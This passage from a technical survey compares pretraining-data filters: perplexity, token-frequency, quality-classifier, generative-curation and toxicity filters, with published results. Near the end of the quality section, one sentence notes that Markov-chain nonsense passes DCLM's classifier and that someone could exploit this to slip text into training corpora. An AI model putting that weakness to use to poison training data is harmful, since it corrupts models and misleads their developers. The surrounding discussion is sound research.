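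Keeping only the most predictable pages would therefore favour some of the worst ones. One remedy is to run repetition rules first, as most pipelines do. Another is to discard the pages with the lowest and highest perplexity. *SynthCoder* (2025) does this with code-completion examples for post-training, removing the 5% at each end. Its reason for removing the lowest scores is different, because the scorer is the model that will be trained on the examples, and a very low score suggests that the model can already produce the answer.

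### Neural models trained on the web itself

Some researchers have dropped the reference corpus and trained the scorer on the same kind of web text it has to sort. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) points out that this changes what the score means. A 5-gram model trained on curated text estimates whether a page resembles that text, while a model trained on the web text itself estimates how difficult the page is. A low score is then not obviously better, so both high and low scores are worth testing.

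Marion and colleagues tested perplexity filtering on a sample of 7.6 billion tokens from Common Crawl that had already passed rule-based filters. They scored the text with several models and kept the portion with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, then trained 124-million-parameter models on each selection. Text from the middle of the range gave the best results. Low-perplexity text gave the worst, and its results deteriorated further as the scoring model got larger. With a 52-billion-parameter scoring model, training on the middle half lowered perplexity on held-out pages by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and the middle 30% did nearly as well.

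The large scorer is impractical at this scale because, by the usual estimates, running it over the sample takes about 30 times as much computation as training one of the small models. The best selection from a 124-million-parameter scorer was 2.2% worse than the large scorer's and slightly worse than no filtering.

Marion and colleagues also compared two small scorers, one trained on Wikipedia and one on Common Crawl. The Wikipedia scorer's best selection was 0.69% better than the Common Crawl scorer's. That selection kept the middle 70% of the text by perplexity, so it excluded the 15% with the lowest perplexity, which were the pages closest to Wikipedia.

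Ankner and colleagues got better results from a small scorer. They trained 125-million-parameter models on random parts of two corpora and used them to choose half of each corpus for models with a billion parameters. One corpus, the Pile, mixes 22 sources, and general web pages make up only 16% of it. The other, Dolma, is 81% Common Crawl. The table gives average scores on 33 question-answering tasks, on a scale where random guessing gets 0:

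| Text used for training | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Half with the highest perplexity | 15.62 | 14.52 |

The half with the lowest perplexity was again the worst, but the best choice depended on the corpus. Keeping the middle half, which worked best on Dolma, slightly lowered the score on the Pile. The paper gives no theory that predicts which part to keep, so a developer has to test it on each corpus. The choices that worked best for models with 1 billion parameters also helped models with 3 billion, raising the score by 2.04 points on the Pile and 0.59 on Dolma.

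Part of the Pile's gain may come from a change in its mixture of sources. Choosing the high-perplexity half nearly doubled the share of two collections of web text and cut the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and biomedical articles to a third or less. Code and formulaic scientific prose are presumably easier to predict than web pages, so this filter removes more of them. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the chosen half did worse on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and logic (2.91 against 4.88) but better in every other category.

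The two teams may disagree about small scorers because they measured success differently. Marion and colleagues mostly used perplexity on ordinary web pages. Ankner and colleagues' filter also failed by that measure. It raised the billion-parameter model's perplexity on held-out text from 7.83 to 8.51 on the Pile, and from 13.53 to 14.33 on Dolma, even though task scores improved. Perplexity on held-out text is a poor way to judge a filter, because a model trained on a selected part of a corpus gets worse at predicting the rest.

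With five times as much training, the advantage from filtering fell from 1.51 points to 0.84 on Dolma but hardly changed on the Pile. When data was scarce, filtering helped only if training required no more than two passes over the original corpus, which is equivalent to four over the filtered half.

Researchers still use perplexity filtering as a baseline. *AutoData* (2026) compares its own selection method with a filter that scores documents by their perplexity under Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and keeps those in the middle of the range. Ankner and colleagues recommend keeping the middle for text that is already heavily filtered.

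### Perplexity correlations

In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) judge each website by whether the models that predict its text well also do well on benchmarks, rather than by how easy the text is to predict. They reason that if those models do well, training on the website should help. The method requires no new language models, because existing open ones can be run on the web pages and their benchmark scores looked up.

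Here is a made-up example with three models and two websites. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the text, in average bits per byte, and the model with the lowest loss ranks first.

| Model | Benchmark errors | Loss on site 1 | Rank | Loss on site 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 |
| B | 40% | 0.80 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 |
| C | 60% | 0.90 | 3 | 0.40 | 2 |

For each pair of models, the method takes the rank of the one with more benchmark errors and subtracts the rank of the other. Site 1 gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and site 2 gets −2 − 1 + 1 = −2. The method prefers site 1, even though every model finds site 2 easier to predict. In symbols, with y for a model's benchmark error and x for its loss on the site, the score is:

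γ = Σ sign(y<sub>k</sub> − y<sub>l</sub>) (rank(x<sub>k</sub>) − rank(x<sub>l</sub>))

The sum runs over all pairs of models k and l, counting each pair twice, which does not affect the order of the websites. Using ranks instead of raw losses keeps one odd model from dominating the sum. The program then takes all the text from the highest-scoring website, then the next, until it has enough. Finally, Thrush and colleagues trained a fastText classifier to tell the chosen websites from the rest. The classifier lets them select single pages and apply the method to websites they had not scored.

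"Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations" scored 9,841 websites with 90 open models. Its first experiments trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens each and ranked seven ways of choosing the text on eight benchmarks. Perplexity correlations had an average rank of 1.75 (1 is best), compared with 3.75 for random selection and 4.5 for DSIR, which looks for text whose short word sequences match a target text. The best classifier from DataComp-LM also averaged 3.75 with its usual English filter, but that filter is a handicap on half of these benchmarks, which involved translations or text in other languages. With a language filter chosen by hand for each benchmark, the classifier's average rank was 1.375, better than that of perplexity correlations.

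A second set of experiments is stronger evidence, because Thrush and colleagues published the plan in advance. It used 22 benchmarks and models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they selected from DataComp-LM's lightly processed pool, perplexity correlations beat that project's own classifier, and the benefit grew with model size. When they selected from a pool that was already heavily filtered, the method didn't help. This was predictable from the correlations, which barely distinguished the websites in the filtered pool, ranging only from 0.23 to 0.33. In the other pool, they ranged from −0.07 to 0.32.

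The method relies on correlation, so a website could score well because good models happen to share some other feature. Its predictions were also less accurate for models with unusual training data, such as Microsoft's Phi. It still needs a standard of quality, but uses a set of benchmarks instead of Wikipedia, so someone has to decide which benchmarks matter.

### Word frequencies instead of a model

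Seo and colleagues argue that a filter can get most of the benefit of perplexity from word counts alone. Ordinary prose mixes very common words such as "the" and "is" with rarer ones that carry the content, in fairly steady proportions. Their program works as follows:

1. It counts how often each token occurs in the corpus and divides by the total, which gives the token's frequency.
2. For each document, it computes the average of the logarithms of its tokens' frequencies.
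3. It also computes the standard deviation of the frequencies, which measures how much they vary within the document.
4. It finds the median of each figure over all documents and discards the documents furthest from either median.

Average token frequency catches pages of line breaks, which are among the most common tokens, and pages of foreign text or odd symbols, whose tokens are rare. The standard deviation of token frequency catches lists of nouns without small connecting words. Neither measure depends on word order, so a page with its words shuffled would get the same scores as the original, although perplexity would catch it.

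The team used each method to choose 3 billion tokens from about 6 billion in Dolma and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the results. The scores are averages over 20 benchmarks, adjusted for guessing:

| Method | Average score | Time to filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 5.78 | none |
| fastText classifier | 7.09 | 3.6 hours |
| DSIR | 7.56 | 4 hours |
| Neural perplexity, middle half | 8.22 | 216 GPU-hours |
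| Token frequencies | 9.20 | 0.25 hours |

Seo and colleagues describe their frequency filter as over 1,000 times faster than perplexity filtering, but they compare its elapsed time with the total GPU-hours for perplexity. Perplexity filtering took 216 GPU-hours, or 27 hours on eight GPUs, so the frequency filter was about 100 times faster in elapsed time. Training the perplexity scorer took 160 of those GPU-hours, and a developer could reuse the scorer on later text. The team also did not test a 5-gram model, which runs on CPUs and would be the natural comparison for a filter that needs little compute.

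The gain in quality also varied by task. Neural perplexity scored slightly higher than the frequency filter on world knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The frequency filter scored higher on language understanding (10.31 against 7.34) and symbolic problems (11.13 against 7.91), but unfiltered text gave the best result on symbolic problems, 13.22. Like Ankner and colleagues' filter, both methods probably removed code and mathematics as outliers, with perplexity filtering removing more.

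Text in a minority language can also look like an outlier. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of their English corpus, the filter marked nearly all of it as noise. When the proportion was above 20%, it marked Chinese pages no more often than chance would. They consider the removal of rare languages an advantage, because a model cannot learn a language from a handful of pages. But the filter responds to a language's share of the corpus, while learning depends on the amount of text. One percent of 6 billion tokens is only 60 million, but one percent of 10 trillion is 100 billion, more than all the Chinese text CCNet found in its snapshot. Running the filter separately on each language avoids the problem.

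### Perplexity filters in 2025 and 2026

For English, many developers now use trained quality classifiers instead of perplexity. Many languages lack the labelled examples of good and bad pages that a classifier needs, but a 5-gram model can be trained on any body of decent text. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the developers trained a KenLM model on a balanced national corpus of modern Latvian and discarded web documents with high perplexity, which were usually noisy, clumsy or barely Latvian. They preferred losing good text to keeping bad text, and they note that Latvian still needs its own quality scorer. Using a balanced corpus instead of Wikipedia may also make the filter less likely to discard text that does not sound like an encyclopedia.

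Perplexity is also still used alongside other filters. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes an eight-stage pipeline for Korean web pages, in which one stage removes documents with abnormal n-gram perplexity.

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (*BhashaKritika*, 2025) used a 5-gram filter on text that language models had written. They generated 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Odia, because the web has little text in most of them. They trained their scorer on 14.5 million samples from Wikipedia, web corpora and earlier generated text. For each language, they set the cutoff at the 80th percentile of scores on a validation set, so a fifth of that set would fail. Yet all their filters together removed less than 5% of each type of generated text.

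The generated text was therefore probably more predictable than the validation text, as one would expect of a language model's output. A perplexity filter can catch generated text that turns into gibberish or switches to another language, but fluent text with false statements will pass. Manoj and colleagues added a classifier that scores accuracy, clarity and usefulness, trained on 384,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

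## Classifiers and language models that judge quality

A perplexity score measures how closely a page fits one body of text, such as Wikipedia, but does not account for how common such pages are on the web. Developers train a quality classifier to distinguish text they have chosen as good from random pages in the crawl. The classifier gives little weight to features that are equally common in both, which helps it separate good pages from merely predictable ones. Most English pipelines now use a quality classifier instead of a perplexity filter.

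Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign to a page:

score = p<sub>good</sub> / (p<sub>good</sub> + p<sub>crawl</sub>)

Here p<sub>good</sub> is how likely the page is among the chosen examples, and p<sub>crawl</sub> is how likely it is in the crawl. Some made-up frequencies show the difference from perplexity:

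| Kind of page | Per million good examples | Per million crawled pages | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated census article | 20 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Explanation of photosynthesis | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| List of search keywords | 0.1 | 50 | 0.002 |

A filter that uses only the good examples ranks the census article first. The classifier ranks it well below the explanation, because such articles are even more common in the crawl than among the good examples.

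### GPT-3 and DCLM

For GPT-3, OpenAI used logistic regression. This method gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words on a page and converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). The good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, according to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023). WebText contains pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3, so Reddit users' votes indirectly helped set GPT-3's standard of quality. The report later discusses an audit of whose writing this standard favours.

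OpenAI kept a page with score q with probability (2 − q)<sup>−9</sup> instead of setting a fixed threshold. That probability is 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and about one in 500 for 0, so a few pages that look nothing like the chosen examples are kept. Stricter filtering can make models worse. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 experiment by Gao in which aggressive filtering reduced the performance of GPT-style models on a wide range of tasks, because resemblance to the chosen examples was a poor measure of usefulness.

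DataComp-LM (DCLM; Dimakis, Carmon and colleagues, 2024) compared several filters on the same web text. Its own filter uses fastText, the program that also labels languages. The filter was trained on about 200,000 documents chosen as good examples and as many random web pages, and it kept the highest-scoring tenth of the corpus. Some of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers written mostly by language models. The rest were popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

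In 2024 tests, models of about 1.4 billion parameters trained on text selected by this word-counting filter scored 30.2 on 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing gets 0. The score was 29.0 with a perplexity filter like CCNet's and 27.5 with neither filter. Asking a language model whether each page would be useful for training took much more compute than the word-counting filter but gave a lower score, 28.6.

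The choice of good examples mattered more than the choice between a classifier and perplexity. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the filter used instruction-style examples, 37.5 when it used an imitation of GPT-3's mixture, and 35.7 when it used Wikipedia alone. Most of these tasks consist of questions, which probably favors a filter that selects answers and explanations.

Speed is another reason for fastText's popularity. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes small models for phones and laptops, uses it because classifiers based on language models need far more computing power to run over a whole crawl. The paper also suggests choosing good examples from text that improves a language model when added to its training, since the same text should help a classifier recognise useful pages.

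### FineWeb-Edu

The team at Hugging Face started from written criteria instead of a collection of good pages. They asked Meta's Llama 3 70B language model to rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Their prompt told the model to add a point for each criterion a page met, starting with some basic relevance to an educational topic and ending with being outstanding for teaching at school level. The team focused on school-level material so that highly technical pages, such as research abstracts, would not crowd out everything else.

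Running a model of that size on trillions of tokens would cost too much, so the team trained a small model to reproduce its ratings. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes this classifier as a network with 110 million parameters that can read up to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Pages that score at least 3 go into FineWeb-Edu, which contains 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the first release of FineWeb.

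*The FineWeb Datasets* reports that training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning, from 33% to 37% on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and from 46% to 57% on ARC (school science questions). Dimakis and colleagues found that DCLM's corpus did better still. After training on 0.28 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM's corpus and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu.

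FineWeb-Edu is still in use. It supplied 79% of the tokens in the first training stage of the English model in *ModernELECTRA* (2026). The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese model, mentions FineWeb-Edu's reputation for improving results in science and mathematics.

### Nemotron-CC

Strict classifiers leave too little text for the longest training runs, such as those on 15 trillion tokens. NVIDIA says that DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard up to 90% of their data. NVIDIA's own corpus, Nemotron-CC, combines three classifiers. One is DCLM's, and each of the other two learned to predict a different language model's ratings of educational value. The pipeline sorts each classifier's scores into 20 equal bands, numbered 0 to 19, and gives every page the highest of its three bands.

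A page therefore needs to score in the top tenth on only one of the three classifiers. This would keep 10% of pages if the classifiers all selected the same ones, and 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or about 27%, if their scores were independent. Combining classifiers keeps more text because they measure quality differently.

The pipeline also replaces some of the lost text with synthetic text. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation*, a language model turns pages in the top two bands into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts. *Nemotron-CC*, by Su, Kong and colleagues, reports that the resulting dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of generated text. NVIDIA's second version has 6.6 trillion tokens. About half come from filtered English web pages, and language models wrote or translated most of the rest.

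Among 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, the one using the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the one using DCLM. The model using the full corpus only matched the DCLM model on that test, but the full corpus has four times as many unique tokens of real text as DCLM. Su and colleagues then trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU but by only 0.5 on average across ten tasks. Much of the gain seems to be specific to exam-style questions, and the generated questions and answers in the corpus may account for some of it.

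Leaked test material could also inflate such scores. Common Crawl highlights *Gaperon*, a 2026 paper by Godey and colleagues on a French and English model, for showing that neural quality filters increase benchmark contamination. A page of exam questions and answers looks like educational text, so a classifier is likely to keep it while discarding ordinary pages. This raises the share of test answers in the corpus, even though the filter only removes pages.

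### Quality or resemblance?

In a study first published as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada and colleagues tested an assumption many developers make, that a classifier works by finding web pages like its good examples. They trained 350-million-parameter models on the highest-scoring pages of RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and varied both the good examples and the share of pages they kept. They always kept enough text to train a model without repeating any of it, so that the effects of repetition would not be confused with those of quality.

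Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier half of the school science test. A filter based on mathematical web pages was an exception. It did worse at its strictest setting, probably because the text became too specialised. In most cases, stricter filtering at first made the models better at predicting the good examples and then made them worse, although they should have kept improving if the filters had been finding text like those examples. When the examples came from OpenOrca (answers written by GPT models) or KnowledgePile (web pages about academic subjects), the strictest filters produced models that predicted them worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

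This follows from the formula for the ideal score, which is high when a page is likely among the good examples and unlikely in the crawl. Good examples that resemble ordinary web pages therefore get low scores too. To check this, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As they made the filter stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The classifier had in effect filtered its own examples, and the tenth it scored highest happened to be the closest to the questions in the ARC-Easy benchmark.

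They also tried CRISP, a method that selects web text to match the mixture of topics in the examples. With OpenOrca as the examples, models trained on CRISP's selection predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. CRISP's models scored higher on ARC-Easy only when the examples were the benchmark's own questions.

Nait Saada and colleagues argue that filtered web text can be better than the good examples used to select it. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus, then used that selection as the new good examples to select the top 1%. A model trained on the top 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, while one trained on the first selection reached 50.1%. Because both selections came from the same crawl, this shows that a second, stricter filter improved on the first, but not that web pages are better than a carefully edited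 collection.

Their last experiment asks whether the scores measure quality at all. They propose that a cleaner corpus should teach a model so efficiently that it predicts dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. In symbols, with L for loss and θ for the trained model:

L(θ<sub>clean</sub>, dirty) ≤ L(θ<sub>dirty</sub>, dirty)

When researchers made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, training on cleaner text usually helped models even on the dirtier text. But training on pages that a classifier scored higher gave no consistent advantage on lower-scoring pages. The researchers conclude that the classifier's scores reflect something closer to style or subject than to quality.

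The test is demanding, however. A model trained on textbooks may predict forum arguments badly because they are a different kind of writing, not because textbooks are poor training material. The benchmark gains are real whatever the score is called, although these experiments used small models and mostly one benchmark. The researchers advise using classifiers to remove bad pages in bulk, not to reduce a corpus to a tiny "golden" subset. Datakit's approach is similar, since it deletes nothing for low quality. Held argues that some relatively poor text is still useful because much of the text a model is given in use will be messy.

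### The Wikipedia-style test

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style more directly in May 2026. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B, an open language model, rewrite each one in the manner of a Wikipedia article. Their prompt told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and with the two educational classifiers from Nemotron-CC:

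| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nemotron-CC, ratings from Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-CC, ratings from Nemotron-4 | 1.18 | 1.59 |

An increase of 0.3 or 0.4 points changes the outcome only for pages that score near the threshold. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, failed in their original form but passed after rewriting. FineWeb-Edu's average score changed least, but even at a threshold of 4, about 1% of pages passed its classifier only because they had been rewritten.

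The pair also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and scored 20,000 pages from each with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in all 26 areas. Scientific pages scored among the highest both before and after rewriting, so a fixed threshold keeps a far larger share of some subjects than of others. A filter for educational text should do this, but it could leave a model with too little training text on subjects its users care about.

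Part of the problem may come from the language model that supplied the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students per page, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. But the researchers had picked the pages from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the average gap on ordinary web pages could be much smaller.

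These results show that presentation affects the score, but some of that effect may be legitimate. A clear article with headings can teach more than the same facts scattered among advertisements. Nemotron-CC's developers deliberately rewrote low-scoring pages in a similar style because they expected this to produce better training text. Qwen may also have added or dropped information while rewriting, and the researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no language models, so their study does not show whether training on the pages that newly passed would harm a model.

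Nonsense is a clearer test, because it is useless however it is presented. Some website owners feed crawlers nonsense generated by Markov chains, programs that choose each word based only on the previous few. The phrases sound normal, but the page means nothing. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that such text passes DCLM's classifier at about the same rate as ordinary crawled pages that have passed language identification. The classifier apparently does not distinguish between the two, though it rejects most of both. Someone who wanted to place text in a training corpus could exploit this weakness or copy the style of an encyclopedia.

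### Generative Curation

A quality classifier cannot restore text that the extractor has dropped, such as the equations in a physics lesson. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces extraction and filtering with a single step. A language model takes a page's raw HTML and follows a written specification of useful training text to either turn the page into clean text or discard it.

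From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. A high yield isn't enough, since a filter that kept everything would have a higher one, so Liang tested whether the extra text makes a good model. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted the text in two sets of evaluations, using bits per byte, where lower is better. Models trained on the new corpus needed up to 12.9% fewer bits per byte than those trained on DCLM or Nemotron-CC.

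A full-sized language model is too slow to process billions of web pages, so Liang distilled it, training smaller models to reproduce its output. The result is a cascade of three models: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. A cascade saves computation when a fast model handles most of the pages, leaving fewer for the others. If the first model discarded nine pages in ten, for example, the next would have a tenth of the crawl to process.

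The cascade makes the same decision as the large model about whether to keep a page in 94.6% of cases. This figure is less impressive if the large model discards most pages. If it kept one page in ten, a program that discarded everything would match its decisions 90% of the time. The results of training are better evidence. For the models with 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters, text from the cascade lowered the best bits per byte by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. The cascade therefore did better than the large model it copies, so the large model's decisions were not the best possible for training. Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb.

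*ReScraper* (September 2026) describes a similar system, a 600-million-parameter model that extracts and cleans a page in a single pass. Its developers trained it on the output of three larger models. Training on the resulting corpus improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model by 3.8% over the best alternative they tried. They argue that one model that reads the whole page can adapt to it in ways that a series of separate models cannot. Liang's cascade is smaller, with under 100 million parameters across its two neural networks, and its results suggest that a series of models can also work well.

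### Criteria in words

A written specification also lets people outside the project examine the criteria for quality. A critic of GPT-3's filter knows that its developers treated Reddit-linked pages as good text, but not which features of those pages raised a score, because that information is spread across the weights for a very large number of words. If a specification instead told the model to discard pages that mainly promote a product, a historian of advertising could read that sentence, object to it and propose a better one.

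FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt was an earlier step in this direction. Its criteria were written in words, so Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could give them to human readers and compare the results. The readers' lower scores show that publishing the criteria does not determine how a model will apply them. A distilled filter adds another source of error. If the classifications from Liang's cascade differed from the large model's on 5.4% of a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages, about 119 million pages would be classified differently for reasons not given in the specification. Liang has released the code and models, so critics can run the filter on pages they care about and see which it discards.

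## Removing toxic text

A quality filter does little to remove insults, threats or pornography, because much of this text is fluent. Developers who want less of this material need a separate filter for it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, scored the documents in two English corpora for quality and toxicity. The most toxic documents had higher average quality scores than the least toxic ones, partly because books combine well-edited sentences with swearing and sex scenes.

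### Four kinds of filter

An address blocklist removes pages based on the website they come from. UT1, a collection of lists from the University of Toulouse Capitole, sorts websites into categories such as pornography and gambling so that schools and other institutions can block them. A program needs only the address, so it can discard a page before extracting any text. But it also discards every harmless page on a blocked site, and it misses abusive threads on general forums and pornographic sites too new to be listed.

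Word-list filtering removes any document that contains a banned word. C4 uses the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The method ignores context, so it treats an obscenity quoted in a court ruling the same as one aimed at a reader. It also misses slurs with unusual spellings and polite arguments that some ethnic group is inferior.

A toxicity classifier scores a whole passage. The best known is Perspective, which Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw developed. It was trained on online forum comments that annotators had labeled for obscenity, insults, threats or attacks on someone's identity. Its scores run from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and its documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the purpose. Longpre and colleagues describe it as far more accurate than word lists, though it mislabels some neutral text and reflects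 its annotators' values. Forum comments are also much shorter than most web pages, so a developer who filters a crawl with Perspective applies it to text unlike its training data.

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw accepted new users only until February. Jigsaw has published about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform, so the training material will still be available after the service ends. A developer can train a fastText classifier on such comments and run it without an outside service.

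The fourth method reverses CCNet's perplexity filter. The developer trains a 5-gram model on harmful text, such as pages from blocklisted sites, instead of Wikipedia, and removes pages with *low* perplexity. For example, if an abusive forum thread scores 150, a news report about harassment 400 and a recipe 900, a threshold of 300 removes only the thread. Because the score depends on how familiar the word sequences are, the filter can catch a harmful page that contains no banned words. But if the harmful sites all carry the same cookie notice, a harmless page that consists mostly of that notice will also score low.

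These methods remove very different amounts of text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took English pages from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and applied several filters to sentences that mention people with a Wikipedia page. They report the results for four groups of people. Averaged over everyone mentioned, the filters removed these shares:

| Filter | Share removed |
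|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.6% |
| A shorter list of hate terms from HateBase | 0.5% |
| fastText classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.4% |
| profanity-check, an open-source classifier | 0.3% |
| Perspective | 0.1% |

The classifiers' figures depend on their thresholds. C4's developers removed every document that contained a word on their blocklist, which discards much more text than removing only the sentences with those words.

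### The arithmetic of C4's word list

Dodge and colleagues counted what C4 contains with and without the word list:

| | Without the list | With the list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that remained. Long documents are more likely to be removed because each additional word is another chance to match the list. Let q be the probability that any one word is on the list, and L the number of words in the document.

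- One word is not on the list with probability 1 − q.
- None of the L words is on the list with probability (1 − q)<sup>L</sup>.
- At least one is on the list with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>L</sup>.

If one word in 6,000 is on the list, the formula gives these chances of removal:

| Words in the document | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 380 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 57% |
| 50,000 | over 99% |

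A made-up corpus reproduces C4's figures. Suppose it has 970 pages of 380 words and 30 pages of 5,000 words, all written in the same style. The list removes about 60 of the short pages and 17 of the long ones, which is 8% of the pages. But those 77 pages contain about 108,000 of the corpus's 519,000 words, or 21%.

In practice, q varies between pages. A pornographic page may contain dozens of listed words and a tax guide none. Long documents may also contain more toxic material for reasons other than chance, since Longpre and colleagues found that the C4 documents Perspective rates as highly toxic are 2.5 times as long as the average. The calculation shows only that length alone could produce the whole gap. A rule based on listed words per thousand would not penalise length this way, and it would keep a novel with one obscenity in 50,000 words, which C4's rule deletes. The list also removes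 a larger share of some groups' writing than of others', as the next section explains.

### What toxicity filtering does to a model

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters to measure how the age, sources and filtering of text affect a model. For the toxicity experiments, they used the Pile and a version of C4 without the word list, and removed near-duplicates from both. They then deleted every document that Perspective scored above a threshold, which they lowered in five steps from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried an inverse filter, which deleted the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

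They tested each model in three ways. To measure toxic output, they gave the model the beginnings of texts, had it write 25 continuations of each and checked whether Perspective scored any of them at 0.5 or above. They added a second set of prompts that mention gender, race or religion. To measure how well a model recognises toxic text, they trained it further on labelled examples and tested it on others. The third test was a collection of question-answering tasks. The table shows changes from the model trained on all of C4, in percent:

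| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Any word on C4's list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not given |

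Stricter filtering made the models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model for moderation. Even the most strictly filtered model wrote at least one toxic continuation for 19.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 41.8% for the model trained on all of C4. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced toxic output by 31% and toxicity recognition by 2.7%.

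Perspective was used both to filter the training text and to score the model's output, so abuse it cannot detect would pass through the filter and then go uncounted in the results. The word list offers a partial check, because it does not depend on Perspective and still reduced toxic output by about a quarter. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective removed slightly more text than the list and reduced toxic output by about a third.

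The loss in question answering seems to depend on the type of text removed as well as the amount. Longpre and colleagues point out that it may come from having less text, since the strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus. But the inverse filter also removed text, and the question-answering score went up.

Small differences in this table mean little, because the team's budget allowed only one training run per model. Their two sets of results for unfiltered C4, from the toxicity and quality experiments, differ by up to 1.9 points on the same recognition test. The steady trend across thresholds is better evidence than any single row.

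### Quality filters can raise toxic output

In the same study, Longpre and colleagues tested the quality classifier that Google used for its PaLM and GLaM models. It gives low scores to text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and scores near 1 to text that does not. These are the changes relative to unfiltered C4, again in percent:

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
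|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.975 | 91% | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Above 0.95 | 84% | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 73% | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Above 0.7 | 46% | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Highest quality (inverse filter) | 73% | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |

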